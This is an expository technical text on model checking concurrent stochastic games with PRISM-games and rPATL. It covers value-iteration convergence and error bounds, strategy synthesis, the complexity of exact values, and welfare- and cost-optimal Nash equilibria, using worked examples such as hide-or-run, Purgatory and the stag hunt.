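When a reward accumulates until a target is reached, value iteration may never converge. For example, when the jammer moves second, the estimates of the expected number of slots are 1, 2, 3 and so on without end. The program therefore first uses graph algorithms to find the states where the side that wants a large total can keep the probability of reaching the target below 1, and sets their value to infinity.

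Loops without reward cause a different problem. Suppose that the sender may also wait, that each transmission uses 1 unit of energy, and that waiting uses none. The sender wants to minimise the expected energy used until delivery. The correct answer is still 2.5, because waiting does not help. The total counts as infinite if the sender waits forever, since the message never arrives, and the jammer is just as dangerous if the sender waits for a while and then transmits.

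Value iteration from 0 gives a different result. If the current estimate is t, waiting gives a new estimate of 0 + t, and transmitting on a random channel gives 1 + 0.6t. At t = 0, waiting looks better because its estimate is lower, so the estimate stays at 0. The recursion leaves every number from 0 to 2.5 unchanged, and the right answer is the largest of these, 2.5.

Kwiatkowska and colleagues compute the value in two passes, following the method of Chen and colleagues. They first replace every reward of 0 outside the target with a small positive number γ and run value iteration from 0. Every loop outside the target now adds a positive reward, so the result is an upper bound on the true value. They then restore the original rewards and run value iteration again, starting from the upper bound. Chen and colleagues proved for turn-based games that the estimates then converge down to the correct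 value.

In the sender's game, suppose that γ = 1. The state "trying" had no reward, so it now adds 1 to the reward for every slot. The reward for waiting also rises from 0 to 1. The total reward for a slot is therefore 2 whether the sender transmits or waits. The first pass gives 2, 3.2, 3.92, ..., approaching 5. The second starts at 5 and gives 4, 3.4, 3.04, ..., approaching 2.5.

The choice of γ affects how long each pass takes. With γ = 0.1, the upper bound is 2.75, so the second pass has much less to do. But waiting adds only 0.2 per slot in the first pass, so the estimate rises by just 0.2 in each of the first 12 iterations. For an MDP, a program can avoid the extra pass by removing the zero-reward loops beforehand, but Chen and colleagues note that this method cannot be adapted efficiently to stochastic games.

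### Positive and negative rewards together

If some rewards are negative, the estimates may not converge. Suppose that a single player wants to minimise the total cost in a game with two states, s and t, and a target. From s, the player can move to the target at a cost of 5 or to t at a cost of −1. From t, the only move is back to s, at a cost of 1. The loop from s to t and back has a total cost of 0, and the player must eventually leave it to avoid an infinite total, so the correct values are 5 for s and 6 for t.

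Starting from 0, the recursion gives:

| Iteration | Estimate for s | Estimate for t |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | −1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 |

The estimates repeat forever and never come near 5 and 6. Kwiatkowska and colleagues give a counterexample with the same pattern, in which one state's value alternates between 0 and −1 and another's between 0 and 1. If the refund were 2 instead of 1, the game would have no finite answer, because the player could lower the total without limit by going round the loop more times before leaving.

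To rule out such cases, Kwiatkowska and colleagues impose a condition on queries about the reward until a target. From any state with a negative reward, whatever the players do, play must with probability 1 reach either the target or a state that has only zero rewards and that play cannot leave. The loop between s and t breaks this condition because the player can stay in it forever. Chen and colleagues do not need the condition for their turn-based games because they allow no negative rewards. It is also unnecessary for totals over a fixed number of steps k, because the calculation ends after k rounds.

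The condition is sufficient for convergence but not necessary. Suppose that each slot costs the sender 1, a delivery pays 10, and the sender wants to maximise its expected profit. The two players could pick the same channel in every slot, so the game does not satisfy the condition. Value iteration would still converge, with estimates of 3, 4.8, 5.88 and so on approaching 7.5, the payment of 10 minus the expected cost of 2.5. An analyst can satisfy the condition here by computing the expected number of slots instead and subtracting it from 10 by hand.

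### Extracting a strategy

The linear program that gives the value of a state also gives the probabilities xᵢ with which the coalition should choose its joint actions there. The dual program gives the opponents' best probabilities by minimising v, subject to the condition that no row brings the coalition more than v. To construct a strategy, the model checker therefore only has to store solutions it already computes.

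The sender's stored solution is to toss a coin in every slot. Whatever the jammer does, the two channels then differ with probability 1/2, so each slot succeeds with probability 0.4. This guarantees an expected number of slots of 1/0.4 = 2.5.

For a query without a step limit, the program keeps only the solutions from the last iteration, which form a memoryless strategy with one probability distribution for each state. Since value iteration is approximate, this strategy may fall slightly short of the guaranteed value, and a player who wants to reach a target may have no strategy that attains that value exactly. When waiting is free, the result also depends on the second pass approaching 2.5 from above. Transmitting looks strictly better than waiting at any estimate above 2.5, but the two look equally good at exactly 2.5, where a program that picked "wait" would produce a strategy that never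 delivers the message.

With a step limit, the best choice can depend on how many steps are left. Suppose that the sender can spend one slot switching to a protected channel, where each later attempt succeeds with probability 0.9 whatever the jammer does. With one slot left, there is no time to switch and then send, so the sender should toss a coin, which guarantees a 0.4 probability of success. With two slots left, it should switch, which raises the guaranteed probability from 0.64 to 0.9. The program therefore stores a separate distribution for each state and each number of remaining steps. If there is no deadline and the sender wants to minimise the expected number of slots, it needs only one rule, which is to switch at once. The expected total is then 1 + 1/0.9, or about 2.1 slots.

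Another way to count steps is to make the count part of the state, as He and Parker do for queries with a step limit. A memoryless strategy can then depend on the time. The 2018 paper has an example with two competing investors, whose profits fall if both cash in their shares in the same month. The model keeps track of the month. Over three months, the strategy that PRISM-games found for the first investor is:

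| Month | Situation | Probability of investing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | start | 0.495 |
| 2 | the rival has cashed in | 1 |
| 2 | the rival has not cashed in, and shares rose | 0.965 |
| 2 | the rival has not cashed in, and shares fell | 0.954 |
| 3 | last chance to invest | 1 |

This guarantees an expected profit of about 4.33, whatever the rival and the market do. In the turn-based version, the best strategy is to invest in the first month, which guarantees only 3.75. Most of the probabilities in the table would be hard to guess, and they depend on the exact numbers in the model.

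## How accurate are the guarantees when play has no fixed end?

When play has no step limit, PRISM-games stops iterating once its estimates barely change, but the remaining error can be much larger than the last change. A game about a single snowball shows how large the difference can be.

### Hide-or-run

Player 1 is hiding behind a small hill and wants to get home dry. Player 2 has one snowball. In each round, player 1 hides or runs, and at the same moment player 2 waits or throws. Player 1 gets home by running while player 2 waits, or by hiding while player 2 throws, which uses up the snowball. If player 1 runs while player 2 throws, player 1 gets wet and loses. If player 1 hides and player 2 waits, they play another round. De Alfaro, Henzinger and Kupferman, in *Concurrent Reachability Games*, adapted the game from a 1981 paper by Kumar and Shiau. Hansen, Koucký and Miltersen, in *Winning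 concurrent reachability games requires doubly-exponential patience*, point out that it appears as an example in a 1957 paper by Everett.

Let v(n) be the probability of getting home that player 1 can guarantee within n rounds. With n + 1 rounds left, the matrix game is:

| | Player 2 throws | Player 2 waits |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 runs | 0 | 1 |
| Player 1 hides | 1 | v(n) |

If player 1 runs with probability x, it gets home with probability 1 − x against a throw and x + (1 − x)v(n) against waiting. Player 1 does best where these are equal, at x = (1 − v(n))/(2 − v(n)). The guaranteed probability is then 1 − x, so

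v(n+1) = 1/(2 − v(n)).

Starting from v(0) = 0, the estimates are 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on. In general, v(n) = n/(n+1), because 1/(2 − n/(n+1)) = (n+1)/(n+2). The estimates approach 1, so the value of the game is 1.

No strategy attains this value because, as in the channel game, player 2 can wait until the first round in which player 1 might run, and throw then. But player 1 can get as close to 1 as it likes by running with a small probability ε in every round. If player 2 throws in round k, the throw hits only if player 1 has hidden in the first k − 1 rounds and runs in round k, which has probability ε(1 − ε)ᵏ⁻¹, at most ε. If player 2 never throws, player 1 eventually runs home. Player 1 therefore guarantees 1 − ε. A smaller ε improves this guarantee but can make the game last longer. With ε = 0.001, if player 2 keeps waiting, player 1 takes 1,000 rounds on average to run.

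De Alfaro and colleagues distinguish three ways in which a player can be certain of reaching a target. The player reaches it "surely" if some strategy gets there in every play, "almost surely" if some strategy gets there with probability 1, and "limit surely" if for every ε > 0 some strategy gets there with probability above 1 − ε. The sender who tosses a coin to choose a channel delivers the message almost surely, while player 1 in hide-or-run gets home only limit surely. Almost sure and limit sure reachability coincide in turn-based games, so the difference between them comes from simultaneous moves.

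The general theory goes back to Everett. According to Hansen and colleagues, he showed that these games are determined and that, for every ε > 0, each player has a memoryless strategy that comes within ε of the value. The player trying to prevent the target from being reached always has a strategy that attains the value exactly, but the player trying to reach it may not.

The same qualification applies to a recent result, Lemma 1 of He and Parker, who study games with uncertain transition probabilities. The lemma states that each player has a memoryless optimal strategy when play has no step limit. Hide-or-run is a special case of their model in which no transition is uncertain, because each pair of actions has only one possible outcome. For the player who wants to reach the target, the lemma should therefore claim only a memoryless strategy that is optimal up to ε. He and Parker argue in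 a proof sketch that a player can ignore how play arrived at a state. That makes memory unnecessary, but it doesn't show that any strategy attains the supremum. The slip doesn't affect the values they compute, which are defined as suprema.

### A small change and a much larger error

In hide-or-run, the error after n iterations is 1/(n+1), while the last change was only 1/(n(n+1)). The error is therefore n times the last change:

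| Iterations | Estimate | Last change | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.909 | 0.009 | 0.09 |
| 100 | 0.990 | 0.0001 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 0.000001 | 0.001 |

A program that stops when the change between iterations falls below one millionth will stop after 1,000 iterations with an error of about one thousandth. It would need about a million iterations and a threshold of one trillionth to reduce the error to one millionth. In the sender's game, a small change does mean a small error, because the error in the expected number of slots is always 1.5 times the last change.

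A graph algorithm avoids the problem in hide-or-run by returning 1 for the starting state. De Alfaro and colleagues give one that finds all limit-sure states, and its running time grows at most with the square of the size of the game.

The graph algorithm no longer helps after a small change to the game. Suppose that reaching "home" wins player 1 a prize with probability only 1/2. This halves every number in the calculation, so the estimates are n/(2(n+1)) and the value is 1/2, which player 1 again cannot attain. Since the value is neither 0 nor 1, the program has to iterate. With a threshold of one millionth, it stops after 707 iterations at about 0.4993 if the threshold applies to the absolute change, and after about 1,000 iterations at about 0.4995 if it applies to the relative change.

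An error of this size can reverse the answer to a threshold query. For example, the program would return false for the formula ⟨⟨1⟩⟩P≥0.4999 [ F prize ], which is true because player 1 can guarantee 0.4999 by running with probability 0.0002 in each round.

The direction of the error also matters, because an underestimate is safe for player 1 but not for player 2. The estimate after n iterations is exactly what player 1 can guarantee within n rounds, so, apart from rounding, player 1 can always secure at least the reported probability. But the program would return true for ⟨⟨2⟩⟩P≤0.4999 [ F prize ], which is false because player 2 cannot hold player 1 below 0.5. When a coalition wants to keep the probability of a crash low, value iteration from below can therefore give a lower probability than the coalition can achieve. For expected totals, the second pass described earlier approaches the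 true value from above, so it gives an overestimate instead, provided that the first pass ran long enough to end above the true value.

### How slow can it get?

Hansen, Koucký and Miltersen built a much harder game by stacking copies of hide-or-run. Dante starts on the first of seven terraces in Purgatory. Each day, Lucifer hides a penny and Dante guesses heads or tails. If he is right, he moves up one terrace, and from the seventh he enters Paradise. If he wrongly guesses heads, he goes back to the first terrace. If he wrongly guesses tails, he is lost forever. With a single terrace, this is hide-or-run, where guessing heads is hiding and guessing tails is running.

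The value is 1 for any number of terraces, but the probabilities Dante needs soon become tiny. Suppose there are two terraces and he accepts a 10% risk of being lost. On the upper terrace he can guess tails with probability 1/11. If Lucifer always hides tails there, Dante needs 11 visits on average to get through. Each failed visit sends him back to the first terrace, so he has to pass it about 11 times and can risk only about 1% each time. If there were a third terrace below these two, he could risk only about 0.01% on it. Each extra terrace squares the risk he can take on the lowest one.

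For n terraces, Hansen and colleagues proved that any memoryless strategy that guarantees Paradise with probability at least 1 − ε, where ε < 1/2, must use a positive probability smaller than

(ε²/(1 − ε)) raised to the power 2ⁿ⁻².

With seven terraces and ε = 1/4, this is (1/12)³², or about 3 × 10⁻³⁵. Even if Dante uses memory, any strategy that guarantees 3/4 lets Lucifer keep him in Purgatory for about 10²⁵ years. The same paper also proves that every such game has near-optimal strategies whose probabilities are at worst doubly exponentially small, meaning that their number of digits grows at most exponentially with the size of the game. *Strategy Complexity of Concurrent Stochastic Games with Safety and Reachability Objectives* (2015) uses a game called the Purgatory Duel to show that the player trying to prevent the target from being reached can face the same difficulty.

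Tiny probabilities make value iteration slow. After n iterations, the estimate covers only what Dante can achieve in n days, and a plan that relies on very rare guesses needs far longer to work. *The complexity of solving reachability games using value and strategy iteration* (Hansen, Ibsen-Jensen and Miltersen, 2010) derives bounds on the number of iterations from this. In its version of the game, Lucifer hides a number from 1 to m. A guess that is too low sends Dante back to the start, and one that is too high loses the game. With N terraces, where N is even, the estimate is still at most 3m^(−N/2) after fewer than 2 to the power m^(N/2) iterations, although the true value is 1. For ten terraces and two numbers, the estimate is still below 0.1 after four billion iterations.

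Many choices in a single state can have a similar effect. With one terrace and ten numbers, 36 million iterations still leave an error of more than 0.1. The paper also proves that, for any game with N undecided states and m actions per player, (1/ε) to the power m^O(N) iterations are enough to bring the error down to ε. A program could therefore stop safely after a number of iterations fixed in advance, but that number is far too large to use.

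These are deliberately constructed worst cases. If every round ends the game with probability at least p, whatever the players do, the error is at most (1 − p)/p times the last change. The usual stopping rule is then reliable, provided the analyst accounts for this factor.

### Bounds from both sides

Bounded value iteration, also called interval iteration, lets a program bound its error by computing a second sequence of estimates that approaches the value from above. If the lower and upper estimates differ by at most 2ε, their midpoint is within ε of the value, as *Widest Path Games and Maximality Inheritance in Bounded Value Iteration* (2025) explains.

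It works well in the following game. Two players each show heads or tails. Player 1 wins if both show heads and loses if they differ. If both show tails, a fair coin decides whether player 1 wins or the players start again. The matrix has 1 and (1 + v)/2 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so each iteration replaces v by (1 + v)/(3 + v). Starting once from 0 and once from 1 gives:

| Iteration | Lower estimate | Upper estimate |
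|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3333 | 0.5000 |
| 2 | 0.4000 | 0.4286 |
| 3 | 0.4118 | 0.4167 |
| 4 | 0.4138 | 0.4146 |

After four iterations, the true value must lie between 0.4138 and 0.4146. It is √2 − 1, or about 0.4142.

In other games the upper estimates never converge to the value. Grobelna and colleagues use a version of hide-or-run in which the ground is slippery. If player 1 runs while player 2 waits, player 1 gets home, falls and gets wet, or stays where it is, each with probability 1/3. The lower estimates (0.25, 0.36 and so on) approach the game's value of 1/2, but the upper estimates stay at 1. If the upper estimate for the next round is 1, hiding appears to be worth 1 whatever player 2 does, even though a player who hides forever never gets home. The recursion therefore selects hiding and returns 1 again.

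The cause is an end component, a set of states in which play can remain forever if both players' choices allow it. In *Stopping Criteria for Value and Strategy Iteration on Concurrent Stochastic Reachability Games*, Eisentraut, Křetínský and Rotar (2019) proved that the simple upper estimates converge when the undecided states contain no end components. For other games, they proposed lowering the estimates based on the actions a player can use to leave the component. A different group's 2009 method had produced "upper bounds" that were sometimes below the true value. According to Grobelna and colleagues, the 2019 method also fails, because its upper estimates do not always converge in games with end components. The method considers single actions, but in a concurrent game, whether play leaves the component can depend on both players' mixed strategies.

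Their own 2025 algorithm adds a correction called deflation to each iteration. It finds the end components in which staying looks at least as good as leaving, and lowers the upper estimates there to the best result player 1 could get by leaving. In the slippery game, player 2 keeps player 1 in place by waiting, and player 1 can leave only by running. If the upper estimate is U, running against a waiting opponent is worth 1/3 + U/3. Deflation lowers the estimate from 1 to 2/3, then to 5/9 and 14/27, approaching 1/2. Larger components may contain smaller ones with worse exits, so the algorithm repeats the procedure inside the larger components. Grobelna and colleagues prove that the upper estimates never fall below the true value and that the algorithm stops for every ε > 0.

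They also write, mistakenly, that player 1 can only approach 1/2 in the slippery game. If player 1 runs with probability 1/2 in every round, it gets home with probability 1/2 whether player 2 throws immediately or waits forever, and player 2 cannot do better by throwing later. So a game can have an end component and still have an optimal strategy.

Two-sided bounds show how large the error is, but they do not necessarily make it shrink faster. In the lottery version of hide-or-run, the upper estimate reaches the correct value of 1/2 in the first iteration, but the lower estimate needs about 500 iterations to come within 0.001 of it. In Purgatory, the upper estimate is correct from the start. The program would have to run for an astronomically long time before the lower estimate came close, but it would not stop early and return a wrong number.

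The published PRISM-games algorithms for concurrent games do not use this method. Kwiatkowska and colleagues describe ordinary value iteration for play without a step limit, and Grobelna and colleagues left an efficient implementation in PRISM-games to future work. The 2026 extension by He and Parker also relies on value iteration. A printed value such as 0.4993 is therefore an approximation with no proven error bound, regardless of how many digits it has.

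### Improving and checking strategies

Strategy improvement, also called strategy iteration, starts from a strategy instead of from estimates. Player 1 begins by choosing each action with equal probability. Fixing this strategy turns the game into an MDP for player 2, and the program computes player 2's best reply to find the value that player 1's strategy guarantees in each state. The program then solves the matrix games with these values, changes player 1's strategy wherever this improves it, and repeats.

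In hide-or-run, player 1's first strategy is to run with probability 1/2, which guarantees 1/2. Putting 1/2 into the matrix gives the next strategy, running with probability 1/3, which guarantees 2/3. The one after that is to run with probability 1/4, which guarantees 3/4. Value iteration gives the same numbers. In general, strategy improvement needs at most as many iterations as value iteration, but each one takes more work because it requires solving an MDP.

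Hansen, Ibsen-Jensen and Miltersen proved that strategy improvement also needs a doubly exponential number of iterations in the worst case. They ran it on the seven-terrace Purgatory, where the true value is 1:

| Iterations | Guaranteed probability of Paradise |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.013 |
| 100 | 0.069 |
| 10,000 | 0.134 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.194 |
| 100,000,000 | 0.248 |

Between the last two rows, the estimate rises by less than one billionth per iteration on average, while the error is still about 0.75. The experiment ended there because standard double-precision numbers could no longer represent the strategies. According to the paper, a strategy that guarantees more than 0.9 needs probabilities with roughly 64 decimal digits.

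Even so, fixing a strategy is a useful way to check an answer. Any strategy for player 1 gives a lower bound on the value once player 2's best reply is known, and any strategy for player 2 gives an upper bound in the same way. In the lottery version of hide-or-run, player 1 can guarantee at least 0.4995 by running with probability 0.001 in each round, and player 2 can keep the value to at most 0.5 by waiting forever. Both checks involve only an MDP, and reliable stopping rules exist for MDPs. Eisentraut and colleagues mention extensions of PRISM and of Storm, another model checker, that implement them.

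### How hard is the exact value?

The game with the value √2 − 1 shows why an exact answer can be difficult even when a good approximation is easy. All its probabilities are 0, 1/2 or 1, but its value is irrational, so no finite number of iterations starting from 0 can produce it exactly. To decide a query such as ⟨⟨1⟩⟩P≥0.4142 [ F win ], a program must determine whether this irrational number is at least 0.4142. In larger games, the value can depend on many such roots.

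Etessami and Yannakakis proved that deciding whether a game's value reaches a given threshold is at least as hard as the square-root-sum problem, which asks whether a sum of square roots of whole numbers is at most a given whole number. The sum can be hard to compare with that number because the two may be extremely close. According to Asadi and Chatterjee's *The Computational Complexity of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (2026), nobody knows whether the square-root-sum problem belongs to NP, the class of problems whose "yes" answers have short proofs that a computer can check quickly.

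In November 2026, Asadi and Chatterjee strengthened the result by proving that the threshold question is at least as hard as PosSLP, the problem of deciding whether a short sequence of additions, subtractions and multiplications produces a positive integer. The integer may have exponentially many digits, so a program cannot simply write it out. The problem remains this hard even if chance plays no part in the transitions, each player has only two actions and the threshold is 1/2. They also gave an upper bound by showing that both a "yes" and a "no" answer can be expressed as the statement that some system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. Programs can decide such statements in principle, but known methods are too slow for practical use.

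In the same paper, Asadi and Chatterjee prove a more favorable result for approximate values. A value that is correct to within ε always has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. The proof contains a strategy for each player, along with lower and upper bounds on what each strategy achieves. The computer applies the recursion once and checks that no lower bound falls and no upper bound rises. To make this test valid, they first replace the game with one that has discounted rewards, in which later rewards count very slightly less. The recursion then has only one solution, so the bounds cannot get stuck as they do in the slippery game.

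The strategies may still need extremely small probabilities, as in Purgatory. Asadi and Chatterjee therefore write each number by adding and subtracting a few powers of two. For example, 2⁻¹ − 2^(−1,000,000) has a million binary digits when written out but only two terms in this form. Earlier methods could also represent near-optimal strategies compactly, but checking those strategies required solving further hard problems.

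This makes approximate values easy to check, but nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for finding them, even for turn-based games.

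## How are Nash-equilibrium questions posed and answered?

A guarantee assumes that everyone outside the coalition works against it. Santos (2020), in *Automatic Verification and Strategy Synthesis for Zero-sum and Equilibria Properties*, argues that this assumption is often too strong, because rational agents may do better by collaborating. The equilibrium formulas of rPATL therefore give each side an objective of its own. For the stag hunt, the query is

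⟨⟨1:2,3⟩⟩max=? ( R[ C≤1 ] + R[ C≤1 ] )

The colon separates the two sides, which together must include every player. The first R refers to player 1's reward structure and the second to the joint reward of players 2 and 3. The objectives must be either both probabilities or both expected rewards. The brackets can contain the same path and reward formulas as before. PRISM-games again merges the members of each side into one player.

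"Max" means that each side wants to maximize its own result, not the sum. The plus sign refers to the sum, which the program uses only to choose among equilibria, selecting one with the largest sum. Kwiatkowska and colleagues call this a social welfare optimal Nash equilibrium (SWNE), or welfare-optimal equilibrium for short.

### The equilibria of the stag hunt

These are the payoffs again, with player 1's first and the coalition's second:

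| | None of the coalition cooperates | Half cooperates | All cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 does not cooperate | 2, 4 | 2, 2 | 2, 0 |
| Player 1 cooperates | 0, 4 | 4, 6 | 6, 9 |

The game has three equilibria:

| Player 1 | Coalition | Payoffs | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| does not cooperate | none cooperates | 2, 4 | 6 |
| cooperates with probability 4/9 | none with probability 2/3, all with probability 1/3 | 2, 4 | 6 |
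| cooperates | all cooperate | 6, 9 | 15 |

In the first equilibrium, a side that started to cooperate alone would get a lower payoff. In the second, the probabilities make each side indifferent between the actions it uses. Player 1's expected payoff from cooperating is 1/3 × 6 = 2, the same as from staying out. The coalition gets 4 if none of its members cooperates and 4/9 × 9 = 4 if all do, but would get only about 3.8 if half did. The third equilibrium has the largest sum, so the query returns 6 for player 1 and 9 for the coalition.

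No equilibrium can give a side less than its guaranteed value, because that side could switch to a strategy that guarantees that value. Here the guaranteed values are 2 and 4, which are also what the sides get in the first two equilibria.

A welfare-optimal equilibrium has the largest sum of any equilibrium, but a profile that is not an equilibrium may have a larger one. Suppose that in the channel game each user wants to be the first to get a message through, and that both count as first if they succeed in the same step. Each user then does better by transmitting immediately, whatever the other does. Kwiatkowska and colleagues find that the only welfare-optimal equilibrium is for both to transmit immediately, and that each then succeeds with probability q. If q = 0.3, the sum is 0.6. If one user waited for the other, the sum would be 1, but the waiting user would get nothing and would do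 better by transmitting.

### When both sides minimise

One might expect a "min" query to return the worst equilibrium, which in the stag hunt has the payoffs (2, 4). Instead, it changes what the players want. In ⟨⟨1:2,3⟩⟩min=?, each side tries to make its own number small, as if the numbers were costs. The same table then has different equilibria:

| Player 1 | Coalition | Costs | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
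| cooperates | none cooperates | 0, 4 | 4 |
| cooperates with probability 1/2 | none or half, with probability 1/2 each | 2, 4 | 6 |
| does not cooperate | all cooperate | 2, 0 | 2 |

The query returns (2, 0), which has the smallest sum. Kwiatkowska and colleagues call this a social cost optimal Nash equilibrium (SCNE), or cost-optimal equilibrium. It isn't an equilibrium of the original stag hunt, where the numbers are rewards, because player 1 could raise its payoff from 2 to 6 by joining the others, and the coalition could raise its own from 0 to 4 by staying out.

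The "min" form suits objectives such as time, energy or the probability of a fault. For two robots that each want to reach a goal quickly, the query is

⟨⟨rbt₁:rbt₂⟩⟩min=? ( R[ F goal₁ ] + R[ F goal₂ ] ).

To answer a question about players who minimise, the program negates every entry in the payoff tables, finds a welfare-optimal equilibrium and changes the signs back. rPATL has no formula for the worst equilibrium among players who maximise.

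### Thresholds and ties

A threshold in an equilibrium formula applies to the sum of the two sides' values. The formula ⟨⟨1:2,3⟩⟩max≥12 ( R[ C≤1 ] + R[ C≤1 ] ) is true in the stag hunt because 6 + 9 = 15, but it would also be true if the selected equilibrium gave 15 to one side and nothing to the other. But if the values are probabilities and their sum is at least 1.5, each side succeeds with probability at least 0.5, since the other can contribute at most 1. A threshold of 2 requires both to succeed with probability 1.

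Several equilibria can have the same largest sum but divide it differently. Suppose that two users choose among three timetables. If they choose the same one, they get (3, 1), (2, 2) or (1, 3), depending on the timetable. Otherwise, both get nothing. Agreement on any timetable is a welfare-optimal equilibrium with a sum of 4. According to Kwiatkowska and colleagues, PRISM-games picks the equilibrium that is best for player 1, here (3, 1). If several are equally good for player 1, the rule is to choose the best of them for player 2, but this never changes the values returned, because the sums are equal and player 2 therefore gets the same in each.

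*Equilibria-based Probabilistic Model Checking for Concurrent Stochastic Games* (2018), an earlier paper from the same group, used a different rule. It selected an equilibrium with equal payoffs where one existed, and otherwise favoured player 1. For the timetables, that gives (2, 2). The sum is 4 under both rules, but each side's value depends on the rule and on which side the analyst lists first. In all but two of the group's later case studies, swapping the two sides' values gives another welfare-optimal equilibrium.

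### Empty threats

In a game with several steps, an equilibrium can depend on a threat that nobody would want to carry out. Suppose user 1 can stay on a slow channel or move to user 2's fast channel. If user 1 stays, user 1 gets a reward of 1 and user 2 gets 5. If user 1 moves, user 2 can either share the channel, which gives both a reward of 2, or jam it, which gives both 0.

In one Nash equilibrium, user 1 stays and user 2 plans to jam the channel if user 1 moves. User 1 would lose by moving, and user 2 already gets its highest possible reward. But if user 1 did move, user 2 would give up a reward of 2 by jamming.

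PRISM-games excludes such equilibria by requiring subgame perfection. In a subgame-perfect equilibrium, no player can gain by deviating alone after any history, including histories that the profile never produces. Here user 2 would share the channel, so user 1 moves and the result is (2, 2). The sum is 4, compared with 6 for the equilibrium with the threat.

When the number of steps is fixed, a subgame-perfect equilibrium always exists, and backward induction constructs one. In *Verifying Equilibria in Finite-Horizon Probabilistic Concurrent Game Systems*, Rajasekaran and Vardi (2025) study how to check whether a given strategy profile is an equilibrium. They limit how many players can act in any one state and give each player a target to reach. They prove that checking for subgame perfection needs only polynomial memory (the class PSPACE), while checking for an ordinary Nash equilibrium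 is EXPTIME-complete, so it takes exponential time in the worst case. Subgame perfection is the stricter requirement, but surprisingly it has the lower complexity, because a program can check each situation separately for a profitable change of action. To check an ordinary equilibrium, the program has to work out a player's best plan for the whole game, and those calculations must be done in sequence.

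### Why unbounded play needs ε

Without a step limit, there may be no exact equilibrium. One example is hide-or-run when player 2 wants to keep player 1 from ever getting home. Player 1 can guarantee getting home with any probability below 1, so it could improve on any profile where that probability is less than 1. An equilibrium would therefore have to get player 1 home with probability 1. But no strategy of player 1 guarantees this, so player 2 could lower the probability by switching strategy.

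An ε-equilibrium is a profile from which no player can gain more than ε by deviating alone. In one such profile for hide-or-run, player 1 runs with probability ε in every round and player 2 throws immediately. Player 1 gets home with probability 1 − ε, so it could gain at most ε by changing strategy, and player 2 cannot gain anything.

The difficulty depends on what player 2 wants. If player 2 only wants to hit player 1, the game has an exact equilibrium in which player 1 always hides and player 2 throws immediately, because player 1 gets home and player 2 cannot hit a player who never runs. Rajasekaran and Vardi report that researchers do not know whether an equilibrium always exists in games where every player wants to reach a target. A 2004 paper claimed a two-player counterexample, but later work found a flaw in it. Kwiatkowska and colleagues therefore define their formulas for unbounded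 play using ε-equilibria, which exist for every ε > 0 and every objective they consider.

### Some equilibrium or every equilibrium

A query that selects the best equilibrium can leave out worse ones. For the stag hunt, it returns (6, 9), although the players could also settle at (2, 4). Researchers in rational verification study properties of the whole set of equilibria. *Rational verification and checking for Nash and subgame-perfect equilibria in graph games* (2023) describes the aim as ensuring that a system satisfies a property in the executions where agents behave rationally, though not necessarily in all others.

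Julian Gutierrez, Michael Wooldridge and their colleagues built a tool called EVE, the Equilibrium Verification Environment, to answer questions about Nash equilibria. *Automated Temporal Equilibrium Analysis* (Gutierrez, Najib et al., 2020) describes the two main problems it solves. E-Nash is the problem of deciding whether a property holds in some Nash equilibrium, and A-Nash is the problem of deciding whether it holds in every one. In the stag hunt, for the property "everybody cooperates", the answer to E-Nash is yes and the answer to A-Nash is no.

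The property being checked need not be any player's goal. In one example analysed with EVE, the players are servers that alternate between serving clients and exchanging updates, or "gossiping". A gossiping server returns to serving clients once another server is gossiping too. Each server's goal is to gossip infinitely often, and the analyst wants to know whether clients will still get service. EVE found no equilibrium in which all the servers gossip forever. In rPATL's equilibrium formulas, by contrast, the analyst can query only the players' own objectives.

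EVE handles games without chance, in which each player follows a deterministic strategy and either achieves a goal or does not. For each possible set of players who achieve their goals, it finds the states where none of the remaining players could achieve their goal by deviating, because all the other players would act together to stop them. It then searches for a play that stays within those states and satisfies the goals of the players in the set. Since EVE uses ordinary Nash equilibria, the threat of punishment deters deviation even if the players would be unwilling to carry it out.

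EVE decides A-Nash by searching for an equilibrium in which the property fails. If there is none, the answer is "yes", even if the game has no equilibrium at all. The running time grows exponentially with the number of players and doubly exponentially with the size of their goals, which are formulas of linear temporal logic. *On the Complexity of Rational Verification* (2022) applies a similar method to players who want a high long-run average payoff, and reduces E-Nash to finding a suitable path through the game.

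rPATL can express one statement about every equilibrium, although only about the sum. If the largest sum is at most 15, then no subgame-perfect equilibrium has a sum above 15, so a "max" formula with an upper threshold covers them all. A "max" formula with a lower threshold, such as the one with 12 above, only establishes that some equilibrium reaches it.

### A bimatrix game in each state

The algorithm works as it does for guarantees, except that it keeps two values for each state, one per side, and solves a bimatrix game instead of a matrix game. It computes each side's entries from that side's rewards and next-state values. It then finds the game's equilibria, selects one with the largest sum of payoffs, and stores its two payoffs as the state's values.

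Consider the channel game with q = 0.6 and two steps, where each user wants to get a message through:

⟨⟨1:2⟩⟩max=? ( P[ F≤2 sent₁ ] + P[ F≤2 sent₂ ] )

With one step left and both users still to transmit, the probabilities of success are:

| | User 2 transmits | User 2 waits |
|---|---|---|
| User 1 transmits | 0.6, 0.6 | 1, 0 |
| User 1 waits | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |

Transmitting is better for each user whatever the other does, so the only equilibrium is (0.6, 0.6). With two steps left, a user who waits while the other transmits can still use the last step:

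| | User 2 transmits | User 2 waits |
|---|---|---|
| User 1 transmits | 0.6, 0.6 | 1, 1 |
| User 1 waits | 1, 1 | 0.6, 0.6 |

If both wait, they reach the situation in the previous table, so the last cell contains 0.6 twice. This game has three equilibria. In two of them, one user transmits and the other waits, and both messages are certain to get through. In the third, each user tosses a coin to decide whether to transmit or wait, and each succeeds with probability 0.8. The program selects one of the first two and returns (1, 1). User 1 alone could guarantee a success probability of only 0.8, by tossing a coin.

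Once one side's objective is settled, the program treats both sides as a single player who maximises the other side's objective, so it can solve the rest of the game as an MDP instead of using bimatrix games. For example, after user 1 has transmitted alone, its probability of success is 1 whatever happens next, so the program maximises user 2's probability of success. It does the same when one side can no longer succeed or has run out of steps.

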